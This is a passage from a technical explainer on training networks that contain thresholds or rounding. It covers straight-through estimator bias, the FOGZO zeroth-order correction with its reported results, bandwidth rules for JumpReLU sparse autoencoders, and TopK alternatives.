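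If the search barely changes the loss, the thresholds were close to optimal for these directions. If it lowers the loss noticeably, either the estimator was biased or training stopped too early. The search can't fix a latent that points in the wrong direction, or correct any mismatch between the autoencoder's loss and the tool's purpose. With labelled examples, a monitor's developer could replace the loss with a penalty for missed detections.

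Nagel and colleagues' search over oscillating weights, described earlier, is a similar test for rounded networks. The equivalent test for a circuit mask is to flip each switch and measure the loss. This takes one evaluation per node and misses pairs of nodes that are useful only together. None of the autoencoder studies discussed here re-set JumpReLU thresholds this way.

### Correcting the STE with loss differences

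One way to reduce the bias is to use loss differences during training. *Zeroth-order* methods change all the weights at once in a random direction and measure the change in loss. They need no derivatives, but their noise grows quickly with the size of the model. *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (2025) derives a bound on the mean squared error that scales as the square of the number of parameters divided by the number of random directions.

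Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, reduce this noise by letting the STE suggest the direction. Their method, FOGZO, has four steps:

1. Compute the STE gradient as usual and scale it to length 1, giving ĝ.
2. Draw a random vector u and a random sign s, and form v = √β sĝ + √(1 − β) u.
3. Measure the loss with the weights moved by +εv and by −εv, where ε is now the size of the perturbation.
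4. Multiply v by the difference in loss divided by 2ε, and use the result as the gradient.

If moving along the STE gradient would lower the loss, the measured difference has the opposite sign and reverses the update. The random part lets training find directions that the STE misses. The weight β starts at 1 and decreases slightly during training, when the STE is more likely to cause oscillation. The decrease must be tiny in a large model because u has one entry for every weight. With 100 million weights and 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁰, the random part is already a tenth as long as the STE part.

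Yang and Aamodt illustrate the problem with a single weight θ that the network rounds to an integer q, with a loss of q³ − q/4. The loss is −0.75 at q = −1, 0 at q = 0 and 0.75 at q = 1, so θ should always decrease. But the slope at q = 0 is −0.25, so the STE raises θ until it crosses 0.5. Then q becomes 1, the slope becomes +2.75, and the STE lowers θ again.

When θ = 0.3, FOGZO with the recommended perturbation size of about 0.29 compares the losses at 0.59 and 0.01. These points round to 1 and 0, so the measured slope is +1.3 and θ correctly falls. If the perturbation size is below about 0.21, both points round to 0 and the STE direction alone gives no gradient. The random part can reach 0.5 in either direction, so it still sometimes detects the step.

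Yang and Aamodt tested FOGZO on networks with 2-bit weights. The table compares results when the whole network uses one fixed gap between allowed values and when each layer learns its own gap. The language model results are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Fixed gap: STE | Fixed gap: FOGZO | Learned gap: STE | Learned gap: FOGZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (images) | 62.7% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
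| ResNet-18 (images) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA, 9 million parameters | 110.0 | 105.6 | 104.3 | 99.7 |

Learning the gap improved DeiT-Tiny more than FOGZO did. Once the gap was learned, FOGZO still improved the language model, but its effect on both image models was smaller than the variation between runs. FOGZO also had a tuning advantage, because Yang and Aamodt chose the final β separately for most models.

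Each FOGZO step needs two extra forward passes, which made it about 60% slower in the paper's timings. To limit the slowdown, the paper used the plain STE for the first 70% of training and FOGZO for the rest. A language model with 30 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, then reached a perplexity of 37.9, compared with 38.3 for an STE run that took the same 3.7 hours and used more data. FOGZO works poorly if the stored weights have only 16 bits, because rounding errors distort the small perturbations.

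Yang and Aamodt did not test FOGZO on autoencoders or circuit masks. It seems more promising for masks, because they threshold parameters directly, as weight rounding does. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, a single loss difference would combine the effects of all 131,000 thresholds, whereas the existing estimator measures each threshold's effect separately.

### A bandwidth for each latent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth with rules from density estimation, but they don't try it. For the one-latent model, balancing the bias against the noise gives

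ε = 2(θ²/(pN))^(1/3)

where p is the density at the threshold and N is the number of examples that training effectively averages over. With θ = 0.2, p = 1 and one batch of 4,096, this gives the 0.043 calculated earlier. A latent with a hundredth of the density needs a window 4.6 times wider, and one with a quarter of the threshold needs a window 2.5 times narrower.

p is hardest to estimate for the rare latents that need the rule most. N is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly the encoder changes. A cautious version of the rule would update each bandwidth slowly and keep it between upper and lower limits.

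*Adaptive Gradient Learning for Spiking Neural Networks by Exploiting Membrane Potential Dynamics* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2025) adapts the width of a rectangular surrogate in each layer, setting it to twice the estimated standard deviation of the membrane potentials. The estimate is calculated from the scale learned by the layer's normalisation step, so it takes almost no extra computation. In a 19-layer network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.9% with a fixed width, 76.3% with a trainable width from earlier work, and 78.5% with the adaptive width.

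Li and colleagues chose the surrogate's steepness at the start of every epoch, using whichever of three values best matched the loss differences in the first layer. On one dataset, the steepness rose from 1 to 4 over the first 80 epochs and then fell to 1.6, so no single value would have matched best throughout.

These results may not carry over to autoencoders. Jiang and colleagues' window is meant to keep gradients flowing through many layers, so at its initial settings it covers nearly half of the membrane potentials. An autoencoder's window has to be narrow enough to reflect what happens at the threshold. Changing only the shape of the pseudo-derivative is less promising, since other kernels barely affected JumpReLU autoencoders and Schoenbauer and colleagues found that the shape hardly matters for rounded weights.

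### Pooling examples across batches

A reader of the JumpReLU paper proposed keeping the density estimate's data across several recent batches. For each latent, the training program could store the last 100 examples that fell near the threshold, with their pre-activations and effects on the loss. This would take only about 100 megabytes for 131,000 latents. Unlike momentum, storing the examples would let the program recompute the estimate at the current threshold.

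Stored examples go out of date as the encoder changes, and a latent with a density of 0.01 and a window of 0.001 would need about 2,400 batches to collect 100 examples. Pooling would therefore work best late in training, when the encoder changes slowly. It also reduces only noise, so it would lower the bias only if the designer used the larger sample to narrow the window.

Pooling may help only a little with common latents, since noise didn't seem to limit Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results. It is still a proposal, and rare latents would be the best place to test it.

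### Fixing the number of active latents

TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders avoid the problem by removing the learned threshold. Researchers have tested both extensively and found results close to JumpReLU's. The main extra computation is finding the largest pre-activations, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a much faster approximate search worked about as well as an exact one.

This removes the bandwidth and the bias in the threshold's gradient, but part of the encoder's gradient is still missing, as it is in JumpReLU. Adding that part to JumpReLU isn't a proven fix. The DeepMind researchers said they had tried pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters too, and that this worked less well than using them only for the thresholds.
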